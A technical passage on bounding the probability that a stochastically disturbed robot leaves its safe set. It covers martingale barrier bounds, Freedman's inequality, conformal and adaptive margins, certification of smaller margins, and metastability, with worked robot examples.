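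Cosner and colleagues (2024) prove both bounds this way. The second weakens very quickly. With γ = 0.2 and a start at h = B, it reaches 0.89 after ten steps, or one second for the hospital robot. From this start, it has the same form as the product bound, with γ in place of the miss rate. This is because the condition restricts only the average. A process that stays at B with probability 1 − γ and otherwise drops to just below zero satisfies the condition almost exactly, and it leaves the safe set about as often as the bound allows.

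The first bound grows linearly with time and reaches 1 after h(x_0)/d steps. It is more useful when d is small.

### From Kushner's theorems to safety filters

Harold Kushner derived bounds of this kind in the 1960s while studying the finite-time stability of random systems. A later stochastic version of Prajna and Jadbabaie's barrier certificates required the certificate to be a supermartingale. This requirement gives a bound for unlimited time, but few real systems satisfy it. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* that no such supermartingale exists unless the noise vanishes near the point where the system is supposed to settle.

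Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) therefore let the expected value of the certificate rise by a small amount c (d above) at each step, and called such a process a c-martingale. If the certificate grows slowly on average and has to become large before the system can escape, escaping takes a long time. Kushner's theorems were mathematically more complete, but he gave no general way to find a suitable function. Steinhardt and Tedrake searched for one by computer among functions of the form e^{q(x)} − 1, where q is quadratic.

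Exponential functions can give useful bounds over many steps. In one reported example, a controller balances a pendulum upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps, and an exit occurs if the pendulum tilts more than 30 degrees. The function in the reported search is zero at the upright position and exceeds about 30 million whenever the tilt is more than 30 degrees. Even if the function's expected value rose by 1 at every step, the bound on the exit probability after an hour would be only 1.2%.

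Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, returned to a more general condition of Kushner's. Their function b is at least 1 on the unsafe states and never negative, like 1 − h/B, and it satisfies

E[b(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ b(x_t)/a + β, with a ≥ 1.

With a = 1 this is the c-martingale condition, and the exit probability is at most b(x_0) + βT. If a is larger, b tends to shrink towards zero, and the bound can become 1 − (1 − b(x_0))·(1 − β)^T. For b(x_0) = 0.1, β = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the linear bound is 1.1, which guarantees nothing, while the second bound is 0.67. Here the second bound requires b to shrink by only about 0.1% per step before β is added.

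Santoyo and colleagues also prove a continuous-time version, where β is a rate per second and T a duration. This bound does not depend on how often the state is checked, unlike a union bound, which grows as the time steps get shorter.

Both methods find their functions before the system runs by checking that certain polynomials are sums of squares, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. In 2023, Cosner and colleagues moved the condition into a safety filter, which requires the expected next value of h to be at least (1 − γ)·h(x_t) at every step.

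Computing this expected value can be hard. Evaluating h at the expected next state is much easier, but the two values differ when h is curved. The main example from Cosner and colleagues is a simulated four-legged robot on a path 1 m wide, with h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line in metres. If the expected next position is on the centre line, h there is 0.25. But any scatter around the line reduces h, so the expected value of h is 0.25 minus the variance of y. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of any concave h is at most its value at the expected next state. Cosner and colleagues therefore subtract an upper bound on the gap from h at the expected next state.

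They estimated this bound at 0.000548 from 15 minutes of walking data and used γ = 0.01. For a robot that starts on the centre line, their theorem limits the exit probability over 100 steps to 63%. The limit would have been 77% if the filter had ignored a gap of this size. In 50 simulated walks with each controller, the filter with the correction had the fewest and smallest violations. In a separate test, they steered a point mass inside a square 500 times and found their bound "quite conservative" compared with the simulated frequencies.

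Mestres and colleagues included this martingale filter in their corridor simulations. It tolerated larger disturbances than their filters before it ran out of admissible inputs, but it did not achieve the level of safety that their filters guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, because their setting corresponds to γ = 0.99, for which the martingale bound already allows an exit probability of 99% after one step.

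### Freedman's inequality

Ville's inequality uses only the expected change in h, so its bound must hold even for a system that loses all its clearance in a single jump. *On Tail Probabilities for Martingales* (Freedman, 1975) proves an inequality that gives much smaller bounds when no jump can be large. The inequality extends Bernstein's classical result on sums of independent quantities to quantities that may depend on the past.

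Let W be a supermartingale that starts at zero, and suppose that it never rises by more than 1 in a single step. W may be negative. At each step, compute the variance of the next change given the past, and suppose that these variances add up to at most ξ² over T steps. Then

P(W_t ≥ λ for some t ≤ T) ≤ H(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²)·e^λ.

If λ is small compared with ξ², H is close to e^{−λ²/(2ξ²)}, which resembles the tail of a Gaussian distribution with variance ξ².

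In 2024, Cosner and colleagues turned this into a safety theorem. In addition to one of the two conditions on the expected value of h, it requires two numbers:

- J, the most by which h can fall short of its expected value in one step;
- σ², an upper bound on the variance of the next value of h, given the past.

The theorem is

P(exit within T steps) ≤ H(λ/J, σ√T/J),

where λ is h(x_0) − dT or (1 − γ)^T·h(x_0), depending on the condition, and must not be negative. The proof splits each change in h into a predictable part and a surprise. The predictable changes can use up only a known amount of the initial clearance. For the robot to leave the safe set, the surprises must use up the rest, λ, and Freedman's inequality bounds the probability of that.

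The theorem does not require h to have an upper limit, so h can simply be the distance to an obstacle. It also requires only bounds on the shortfall and the variance, so the distribution of the disturbance may change during the mission as long as those bounds hold.

When h has an upper limit B, Cosner and colleagues prove that the new bound is at least as good as Ville's if λJ ≥ σ²T and λ ≤ B − 2.6J. The first condition means that the accumulated variance must be small compared with the available clearance, and the second that the start must not be too close to the upper limit. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

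They tested the theorem on the system x_{t+1} = 0.99·x_t + w_t with h = x, for which the worst-case guarantee was only h ≥ −100. They drew w_t from three distributions between −1 and 1, ran 1,000 simulations with each, and compared the results with their bound for missions of up to 400 steps. The bound was always above the simulated frequencies, and it was far more informative than the worst case for many levels of h. If x starts at zero, the worst case allows h to reach −63 within 100 steps, whereas the theorem limits the probability of h falling below −30 in that time to 3.4%.

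The bound weakens over time because λ contains the factor (1 − γ)^T, which is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.018 after 400. After 400 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the probability that h has fallen below −90 is at most 93%, although the simulated system stays close to zero.

Their second test used a simplified model of a two-legged robot that walks around a circular obstacle, taking three steps per second. The distance to the obstacle, h, has no upper limit, so Ville's inequality applies only if h is capped. Random disturbances pushed the robot's position and velocity at every step. Cosner and colleagues simulated 5,000 walks and compared the frequency of collisions with the theorem's bound for several disturbance sizes and values of γ. The bound rises gradually as the disturbances become larger, whereas a worst-case analysis of the same walk gives only the earliest step at which a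 collision is possible.

### Applying Ville's inequality to a curved function of h

Another improvement keeps Ville's inequality but applies it to a different process. In the bounds above, W rises in proportion to the fall in h, so losing the first tenth of the clearance counts as much as losing the last. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, replace this straight line with a curve that is nearly flat when h is large and steep when h is small. With the function e^{−ah}, for example, the filter requires that

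E[e^{−a·h(x_{t+1})} | past] ≤ e^{−a·h(x_t)} + β,

and the exit probability is at most e^{−a·h(x_0)} + βT.

One comparison used a pendulum that starts upright, with h = 1, and has to stay near that position for 100 steps. The straight line bounded the probability of an exit at 21.1%, the square (1 − h)² at 0.16%, and the exponential with a = 10 and β = 0.00001 at 0.10%. The exponential also needs no upper limit on h, but the filter becomes stricter as a increases, because rare large falls in h then weigh more heavily. The calculation assumes Gaussian disturbances with a known covariance.

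The method also covers several obstacles by adding their exit probabilities. In a simulation with four round obstacles and 300 steps, Fushimi and colleagues report a bound of 0.30%. With their parameters, however, βT alone is 0.30% for each obstacle, so the sum for all four is at least 1.2%. None of the 200 simulated runs hit an obstacle.

### From a conformal margin to an exit probability

None of these theorems includes a miss rate. To connect them with conformal margins, an engineer has to work out how much clearance the robot loses on average when misses occur with a given probability.

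Take a robot that patrols a wide lobby. Measure its clearance in metres, cap it at B = 1, and let the filter enforce

h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − c ≥ min(h(x_t), B).

This is stricter than the usual barrier condition. Whenever the robot is less than a metre from an obstacle, it must plan to gain at least c of clearance. In a corridor where the clearance is always below a metre, the robot would have no admissible input at the centre. We assume that it always has an admissible input in the lobby.

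If the error stays within the margin, the next clearance is at least min(h(x_t), 1), so the capped clearance does not fall. If the error exceeds the margin, the capped clearance falls by at most the excess, E_t − c. Suppose the margin is 3 cm and the error never exceeds c_max = 13 cm. A miss then costs at most 0.1 m. If the conditional miss rate is α = 0.01, the expected capped clearance falls by at most

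d = α·(c_max − c) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

per step. For a robot that starts at 0.9 m and drives for 100 steps, Ville's inequality gives an exit probability of at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.1)/1 = 0.20. If the engineer counts any miss as a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

Freedman's inequality also requires J and σ², which depend on how the clearance changes between misses. In the simplest case, the clearance changes only when a miss occurs. Each step has a probability of exactly 1% of a miss, which reduces the clearance by exactly 0.1 m. The expected fall is 0.001 m per step, so a miss leaves the clearance 0.099 m below its expected value, and J = 0.099. The variance per step is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1² = 0.000099. With λ = 0.8, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

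In this case the exact probability is also easy to find. Nine misses bring the clearance down to zero, which is still safe, so an exit requires ten. The probability of ten or more misses in 100 independent steps is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. For longer missions, the bounds and the exact value are:

| Steps | Any miss counts as failure | Ville | Freedman | Exact (ten or more misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
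| 200 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | no bound | no bound | 0.54 |

After 1,000 steps the expected loss of clearance is 1 m, more than the robot had at the start, so neither martingale bound applies. The exact probability of an exit, 0.54, is high because the clearance in this example never recovers. A real robot under this filter would usually regain some clearance between misses.

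The exact column is still an upper bound if the clearance can rise between misses. A step without a miss never lowers the capped clearance, so an exit still requires at least ten misses. If the miss rate is at most 1% whatever has happened so far, ten or more misses are no more likely than with independent misses at exactly 1%.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) proves an identity that explains why Ville's figure is so much larger than the exact one. The identity splits the starting value of a non-negative supermartingale into four parts. The first is the threshold multiplied by the probability of reaching it, the only part that Ville's inequality keeps. The others are the average overshoot beyond the threshold, the expected decrease along the way, and the value left over in runs that never reach the threshold. For the patrol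 robot over 100 steps, W starts at 0.2 and the threshold is 1. A typical mission has one miss and ends with a clearance of 0.8 m, where W is still 0.2, so almost all of the starting value is left over in missions that end safely.

De la Peña and colleagues also show how to reduce this slack when the process has a known minimum. In the example, the clearance never exceeds 0.9 m, so W never falls below 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from both the starting value and the threshold lowers the bound from 0.20 to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Capping the clearance at 0.9 m instead of 1 m gives the same bound.

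Applying Ville's inequality to a curved function helps far more. With an exponential function of the number of misses and the best exponent, the bound for 100 steps is 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is smaller than Freedman's figure, partly because under the 2024 theorem a clearance of exactly zero counts as an exit, which allows for only nine misses.

### The size of a miss

The small probabilities in the table depend on the limit of 0.1 m per miss. If a miss could reduce the clearance by 0.2 m, five misses could cause an exit, and the exact probability over 100 steps would rise from 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.003. At 0.5 m, two misses could cause an exit, and the probability would be 0.26. If a single miss could remove the whole clearance, the probability would be 0.63, the same as when every miss counts as a failure.

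Conformal prediction does not provide such a limit, because a conformal margin controls how often the error exceeds c but not by how much. The limit in the example came from c_max, so the argument still uses a worst-case bound on the error. The advantage over robust control is that the robot can keep the smaller margin of 3 cm instead of using c_max as the margin, and c_max affects only the calculated risk.

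An engineer who doesn't know c_max can use a second conformal threshold in its place. Suppose calibration shows that the error exceeds 13 cm with probability at most 0.0001 per step. By the union bound, the probability of any such error in 100 steps is at most 0.01, and the engineer adds this to the exit probability calculated for smaller misses. The second threshold requires at least 9,999 calibration errors, and the 0.01 it adds is far larger than the 8 × 10⁻⁸ from the smaller misses.

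### Why the miss rate has to be conditional

The calculation also assumes a conditional miss rate, which split conformal prediction does not provide. Even when errors are independent, reusing one margin at every step raises the risk. With 1,000 calibration errors, the probability of ten or more misses in 100 steps, averaged over calibration sets, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 15 times the figure in the table.

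Clustered misses have a much greater effect. In the earlier example of badly balanced loads, one mission in 100 has a miss at every step. If each miss reduces the safety margin by 0.1 m, that mission always ends in an exit, so the exit probability is 0.01, more than 100,000 times the figure for independent misses.

A marginal miss rate of 1% still limits the risk. The expected number of misses in 100 steps is at most one, and an exit requires ten, so the probability of an exit is at most 0.10. This is slightly better than the 0.11 from Ville's inequality with the lower cap, and it requires no assumption about how misses depend on one another. Without such an assumption, the bound cannot be improved, because a tenth of missions could have exactly ten misses each and the rest none. Over 1,000 steps, the expected number of misses can reach ten, and the bound rises to 1.

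## Margins adjusted or certified during operation

So far the engineer has fixed the margin before the mission starts. The robot can also change the margin as it drives, because it can compute each error E_t one step later, when it measures where it has ended up. This requires no recorded deliveries. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the margin to bring the share of misses towards a target. Another method tests smaller margins while the robot drives with a safe one. Both methods have guarantees that hold for unlimited time, but these don't ensure that the robot stays safe that long.

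### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed adaptive conformal inference for forecasting data whose distribution changes over time. The margin at step t is the conformal quantile of past errors, but for a working miss rate α_t instead of the target α. After each step, the working rate changes by

α_{t+1} = α_t + η·(α − m_t),

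where m_t is 1 if the step was a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers α_t, so the next margin is larger. A step without a miss raises α_t slightly, so the next margin is smaller. If α_t falls below 0, the margin is infinite and no miss can occur. If α_t rises above 1, the margin is minus infinity and every step counts as a miss.

These two extremes keep α_t between −η and 1 + η, because it can only rise once it is below 0 and can only fall once it is above 1. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

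number of misses = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/η.

The last term stays bounded as T grows, so the share of misses approaches α. The proof assumes nothing about the errors, which need not be exchangeable and may depend on the margin. The result therefore holds despite the circularity that causes problems for split conformal prediction.

In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès used α = 0.1 and η = 0.005. For the hospital robot, these values guarantee between 419 and 621 misses in a ten-minute delivery of 6,000 steps. The rule forces at least the lower number of misses because it never settles on a fixed margin. If the misses stopped, α_t would climb until the margin was too small, so the longest possible stretch without a miss is about 2,010 steps, or a little over three minutes. Some of these forced misses are harmless, because a filter can use a margin of zero whenever the rule gives a negative one.

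The misses can also come in bursts. Suppose the robot leaves a dry corridor for a wet lobby, where every error is larger than any in its record. If α_t is 0.1 at that moment and the record stays the same, the next 23 steps are all misses. If a long quiet stretch has raised α_t to nearly 1, more than 220 misses can follow in a row, which is 22 seconds of driving. Adding new errors to the record shortens such bursts. A larger η makes the margin react faster but also fluctuate more.

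Bursts were mild in the original application. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a rate of 10%, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed working rate failed. A later extension, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also bounds coverage over shorter periods, in terms of how much the distribution shifts. Good coverage over 500 steps is useful to a forecaster when each step is a day, but the robot takes 500 steps in 50 seconds.

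Even if conditions never change, the long-run average is a poor guide to the miss rate at a given moment. With an ideal margin, which each error exceeds independently with a probability of exactly 10%, the number of misses in a year of continuous driving would have a standard deviation of about 5,300. Adaptive conformal inference keeps the number of misses at most 21 above and 181 below 10% of the steps, which it can do only by adding misses after stretches with unusually few. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method that keeps the surplus or shortfall within a fixed number must, in the worst case, disagree with an ideal margin on a fixed fraction of steps, however long it runs and even if the data are independent. If the deviation may grow with the square root of T, a method can match the accuracy of split conformal prediction on independent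 data.

The product and martingale bounds both require a miss rate that holds at every step given the past, so an engineer cannot use the target α of adaptive conformal inference in either.

### Long-run averages in safety filters

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a filter that works from camera images. A neural network estimates a safety value for each proposed action, roughly the smallest clearance the vehicle would later reach if it then acted as safely as possible. When the value is too low, the filter switches to a learned backup policy. The method, ACoFi, raises the switching threshold when the network has recently overestimated these values. In the long run, at most a share α of steps violate the safety constraint because of an action the filter allowed. Huriot and colleagues call this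 a "soft safety guarantee", and they do not assume that the backup policy is safe.

In a simulated car with α = 0.2, the guarantee would allow about 120 misses in a run of 600 steps. The safety value fell below its threshold at no more than 2.4 steps per run on average, compared with up to 4.8 for a filter with a fixed threshold. In a harder task, where a car had to find goals among fixed and movable obstacles, the value was negative at an average of 20 of 1,000 steps with α = 0.1, compared with 140 for the fixed threshold and 287 without a filter. The car also reached fewer goals, 0.8 per run compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold. These counts are based on the learned safety value, not on collisions. Huriot and colleagues note that the car may still recover from a state with a negative value, because the network only approximates the true value.

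Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, extend the idea to a planner that looks several steps ahead. They use quantile tracking, a simpler rule that adjusts the margin itself:

c_{t+1} = c_t + η·(m_t − α).

With α = 0.1 and η = 1 cm, for example, a miss raises the margin by 0.9 cm and every other step lowers it by 0.1 cm. The planner needs a margin that covers the next half-second, or ten steps, and whether the margin was large enough can be checked only after that half-second. Cherenson and Panagou therefore keep ten thresholds and update them in turn, each with the result of the forecast that used it ten steps earlier. The score for a forecast is the largest gap, over any part of the half-second, between the measured change in the state and the change the model predicts. This avoids having to measure acceleration. To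 turn the score into a bound on the disturbance at every moment, they assume a limit on how fast the disturbance can change.

In a simulated test of the method, a quadcopter had to fly between obstacles in gusty wind while a neural network learned the aerodynamic forces. The conformal bound covered the disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%, and the quadcopter reached its goal. With a disturbance observer in place of the conformal bound, coverage was 50% and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. With the network's learning switched off, the conformal bound still covered the disturbance 94% of the time, but it was so large that the quadcopter could not pass between the obstacles.

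The theorem explains little of this success. It guarantees that the probability of staying safe over the next half-second, averaged over an infinitely long flight, is at least 90%, provided the planner always finds a permitted input. The test flight lasted five seconds, so each threshold had fewer than ten updates. Because the half-second windows overlap, one unsafe moment makes about ten of them unsafe, so an average of 90% would allow an unsafe moment roughly every five seconds.

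A long-run average also requires the run to continue after a failure, but a quadcopter that has hit an obstacle has no later steps to bring its average back to the target.

If the task rewards operating close to the boundary, the permitted misses do lead to exits from the safe set. Wu, Ong and colleagues deliberately chose such tasks in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026). In one, which involved a car in a valley, a controller using standard adaptive conformal inference with α = 0.1 was outside the safe set for 5.98% of 10,000 steps. With α = 0.01, it was outside for 0.89%, or 89 steps.

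Wu and colleagues criticise the standard rule for reacting the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. When a miss takes the system out of the safe set, their version lowers α_t further, in proportion to the severity of the violation. This reduced the 5.98% to 1.53%. In another test, where the dynamics changed during the run and α was 0.5, there were ten violations before the system recovered under the standard rule and one under the new rule. The new guarantee limits the average severity of violations as well as their frequency, but it is still a long-run average.

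### Testing a smaller margin

In the method of Trakas and colleagues, the robot starts with c_max, the margin that the error never exceeds, and while using it checks whether smaller margins would have been enough. It can check them without using them because each observed error shows which of them it exceeds.

For a candidate c, the test looks for evidence against the hypothesis that the probability of an error above c is at least α at every step. The evidence starts at W_0 = 1 and changes by

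W_{t+1} = W_t·[1 + g·(α − m_t)],

where m_t is now 1 if the error exceeded the candidate, and the gain g is a number between 0 and 1/(1 − α). If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the factor in brackets is at most 1, whatever has happened before. W is then a non-negative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. When W does reach 1/ε, the test certifies the candidate. Statisticians call such a W an e-value, and a test "anytime-valid" if one may check it after every observation and stop whenever the evidence suffices. (Trakas and colleagues write δ for ε, but δ is already the mission failure budget here.)

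The example uses α = 0.1, g = 1/2 and ε = 0.05. Each step without a miss multiplies the evidence by 1.05, each miss multiplies it by 0.55, and the test certifies a candidate once the evidence reaches 20. This takes 62 consecutive steps without a miss (1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6), or 6.2 seconds for the hospital robot. With one miss, it takes 75 steps in total.

Accepting any margin that goes 62 steps in a row without a miss would be simpler, but every bad margin would eventually pass. If the true miss rate were 10% and the misses independent, a run that long would occur after about 6,900 steps on average. In the evidence test, earlier misses count against later runs. At a miss rate of 10%, the natural log of W falls by about 0.016 per step on average, and the probability that W ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

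The test can also be too strict. With g = 1/2, the evidence tends to grow only if the true miss rate is below about 7.5%, so a margin with a 9% miss rate may never pass. Trakas and colleagues therefore run the test with several gains and average the results. They test all candidate margins at the same threshold without a union bound, because an error that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one.

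### Allowing for rising risk

A certificate shows only that the candidate margin's miss rate was below α at some step during the test. It doesn't identify the step, and the miss rate may have risen since then, for example because the floor became wet. In an example with simulated stock losses, the miss rate of one certified margin later rose back above α.

Trakas and colleagues therefore use two limits, a lower one, α, for the test and a higher one, α₀, for operation. The robot may use a certified margin only while it can show that the miss rate has risen by at most α₀ − α since any step of the test. The bound on this rise is

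L_x·‖x_t − x_s‖ + L_u·‖u_t − u_s‖ + Δ_t,

where s is the step of the test for which the sum is largest. The first two terms limit the effect of a different state and input, and Δ_t limits the effect of a change in the disturbance. If the sum is too large for every certified margin, the robot returns to c_max. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the miss rate given the past is at most α₀ at every step, for unlimited time.

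The engineer must know L_x, L_u and Δ_t in advance, which requires bounds on the true dynamics and on how fast the disturbance can change. The iterative method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires similar knowledge, but its sensitivity bound grows exponentially with the length of the run, whereas these constants concern a single step. The constants would be unnecessary if the errors were independent draws from one distribution. For that case, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, construct margins whose true miss rate, with high probability, stays below the target at every size of a growing calibration set.

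Since old certificates lose their value as conditions change, the robot starts new tests at regular intervals and divides the failure budget ε among them. This division works over unlimited time because the number of steps a test needs grows only logarithmically as its share of ε shrinks. The same approach failed for conformal margins because tiny shares require enormous calibration sets. With the factor of 1.05 from the example and the division that Trakas and colleagues use, the first test would need 76 steps without a miss, the thousandth 298 and the millionth 468.

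### The maze experiment

Trakas and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated wheeled robot in a maze of 9 by 9 metres with walls and cones. A random push of at most 1 cm displaced the robot at every step of 0.2 seconds, so c_max was 1 cm, and the candidates ranged from 3 to 9 mm. The limit α₀ was 0.30. Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking aimed for the same 30% as a long-run average. Each method drove 200 runs per setting. The certified results below are for α = 0.25 and ε = 0.20, with a new test every 50 steps:

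| Method | Mean margin (share of c_max) | Steps at which the barrier condition failed | Runs in which the miss rate ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always c_max | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, loosest bound on rising risk | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, tightest bound on rising risk | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |

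The last column refers to the probability of a miss at a given moment, which Trakas and colleagues could calculate because they had programmed the disturbance. The certified versions also stayed within the limit at the four other settings in their main comparison. In a wider grid of 3,000 combinations, about 5% had runs that exceeded the limit, or might have, given the accuracy of the calculation. All of these combinations had α₀ at 0.25 or lower. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds only with probability 1 − ε.

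How much time certification saves depends on how tightly the engineer can bound the rise in risk. With the loosest bound, the robot used c_max almost all the time and took 54.4 seconds, no less than with c_max alone. The tightest bound, which took into account the shapes of nearby obstacles and that the pushes had no preferred direction, cut the time to 51.3 seconds, compared with 51.2 for quantile tracking. In a separate test with an intermediate bound, disturbances could change ten times as fast, and the robot used c_max for practically the whole mission. When Trakas and colleagues omitted the allowance for rising risk, 12% of these runs exceeded the limit.

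The maze results cannot rank the methods by collisions because there were none. Even without a filter, the robot reached the goal in every run, in 42.2 seconds on average. In a second experiment, in a corridor with cones, the unfiltered robot hit something in every run, but a filter with a margin of zero prevented collisions. The robot also reached the goal without contact when using adaptive conformal inference or quantile tracking, although their peak miss rates averaged 57% and 60%, about twice the limit.

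### What the certificate implies for a mission

A bound on the miss rate at all times is not a bound on misses. A die that is certified fair for ever still shows a six about once in six throws, and a robot whose miss rate never exceeds 30% may have a miss at three steps in ten. Trakas and colleagues work out what follows for a mission of T steps. If the robot starts in the safe set, then for T > n₀

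P(exit within T steps) ≤ ε + 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T − n₀).

Here n₀ is the smallest number of steps after which any test could certify a margin. Until then the robot uses c_max and cannot leave the safe set. The rest of the expression is the product bound plus the probability ε that a certificate is wrong.

For the setting in the table, n₀ is 7. The bound is 0.50 one step after n₀, 0.71 after two steps, 0.96 after four and above 1 after five. It therefore gives no guarantee beyond the first 2.4 seconds of the 51-second mission.

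A smaller α₀ would help, but the tests would take much longer. If the hospital accepts an exit in 1% of ten-minute deliveries and allots half of this to wrong certificates and half to misses, the miss rate must be at most about 8 in 10 million. Even with the largest possible gain and no allowance for rising risk, certifying this rate takes 6.3 million steps without a miss, or more than a week of continuous driving at c_max.

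The corollary is so weak partly because it treats every miss as an exit, although misses were harmless in the experiments. The certificate is more useful when combined with a count of how many misses the robot can survive, since it supplies the conditional miss rate needed to bound the exit probability from that count. For example, the patrol robot in the lobby starts with 90 cm of clearance and loses at most 10 cm per miss, so an exit requires ten misses. If α₀ is 0.01, the probability of ten misses within 100 steps is at most 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the exit probability is therefore at most ε + 8 × 10⁻⁸. For ε = 0.001 and a test limit of α = 0.005, certification requires at least 1,379 steps without a miss, or about two and a half minutes, and no offline data.

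Almost all of the remaining risk in that calculation is the chance that the certificate is wrong, which does not grow with time. The bound on the risk from misses does grow, reaching 0.54 after 1,000 steps.

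## When a system can stay safe indefinitely

The bounds on the risk from misses all weaken with time, even for a robot that will stay safe indefinitely. For other systems, the true probability of staying safe falls to zero whatever the controller does.

### Unavoidable risk

Suppose that from every safe state, the probability of an exit within the next m steps is at least ε. Then

P(no exit in T steps) ≤ (1 − ε)^⌊T/m⌋,

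where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To see why, divide the mission into blocks of m steps. If the robot is still safe at the start of a block, it is in some safe state, and from there it survives the block with probability at most 1 − ε. Multiplying over the complete blocks gives the result. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, prove it for systems whose future depends on the past only through the present state.

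This is the product bound in reverse, with a lower limit on the risk giving an upper limit on survival. If a robot has at least a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set within ten minutes from every safe state, its probability of staying safe is at most 87% for a day, 36% for a week and about 10⁻²³ for a year. Its mean time to an exit is at most m/ε steps, which here is 10,000 minutes.

In the Gaussian example from Cosner and colleagues, x_{t+1} = u_t + w_t with safe states |x| < 1, the state can leave the safe set at any step. The controller's best choice is to aim for the middle with u_t = 0, which keeps the next state safe with probability 0.683. Planning ahead does not help because the next state does not depend on the present one, so even the best controller stays safe for ten steps with a probability of only 0.683¹⁰, or about 0.02.

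With less noise, the probability of staying safe forever is still exactly zero, but failure may take so long that it doesn't matter. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the mean time to an exit is 1.7 million steps, which is two days at ten steps per second. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the mean time is about 200 trillion years.

### Mean time to failure

Physicists call something "metastable" if it lasts a long time but is certain to fail eventually, such as a diamond. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applies the idea to legged robots. Their simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls down a slope from spoke to spoke. It gains speed as it descends and loses some each time a spoke hits the ground. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it settles at a fixed speed and rolls forever.

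Byl and Tedrake then made the ground uneven by drawing the slope at each step from a nearly Gaussian distribution with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails when it is too slow to roll over the next spoke. They divided the possible speeds into 250 values, added a state for a wheel that has stopped, and calculated the probability of moving from each state to every other. The mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps.

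This figure is almost the same for every starting speed, because the starting speed's influence roughly halves with each step. After a few steps, the distribution of speeds among wheels still rolling stops changing, so the probability that such a wheel fails at the next step is constant, at about 1.55 in a million. The probability of surviving T steps is then close to 0.99999845^T. About 0.9% of wheels fail within 6,000 steps, half fail within 446,000, and 37% last longer than the mean.

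If the failure rate is constant, an engineer can learn about long missions from many short ones. For example, if the hospital robot had a constant failure rate and left the safe set in 1% of ten-minute deliveries, its mean time to failure would be 16.6 hours. The rate would not be constant if the wheels wore down or the floors became wetter in winter.

Mean time to failure can also serve as a design goal. Byl and Tedrake computed a controller that approximately maximises it for a simulated two-legged walker, and reported that accounting for the terrain's randomness can make the walker much more stable.

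### Absorbing sets

The argument for geometric decay requires some risk of leaving the safe set from every safe state, so it fails if the system never leaves from some of them. Tkachev and Abate call a set absorbing if, from each of its states, the next state is also in the set with probability 1. A system in an absorbing subset of the safe set stays safe forever with probability 1.

They prove that for many systems there is no middle ground. Their theorem has two conditions. The safe set must be compact, which for the systems here means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The system must also be weakly continuous, which means roughly that a small change in the present state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. Then there are two possibilities:

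- The safe set contains a non-empty absorbing subset, and the system can stay safe forever from there.
- It contains none. For some number of steps m, the probability of an exit within m steps is then above some fixed positive value from every safe state, and survival decays geometrically.

In the first case, a state outside the absorbing subset can have any probability of permanent safety between 0 and 1, depending on how likely the system is to reach the subset before it leaves the safe set. In the second case, every state has probability zero. Under these conditions, no system can have a best state with a 50% chance of permanent safety.

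If the safe set is unbounded, a system can have a high probability of staying safe forever even though every step carries some risk. Suppose a robot drives away from a wall across an endless field, moving 1 m further away at each step plus a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m. A large enough error could throw it back into the wall from any distance. But the process e^{−2x}, where x is the distance in metres, is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that a robot starting 3 m away ever hits the wall is at most e^{−6}, or about 0.25%. The total risk over infinite time stays small because the risk at each step shrinks fast enough as the robot moves away.

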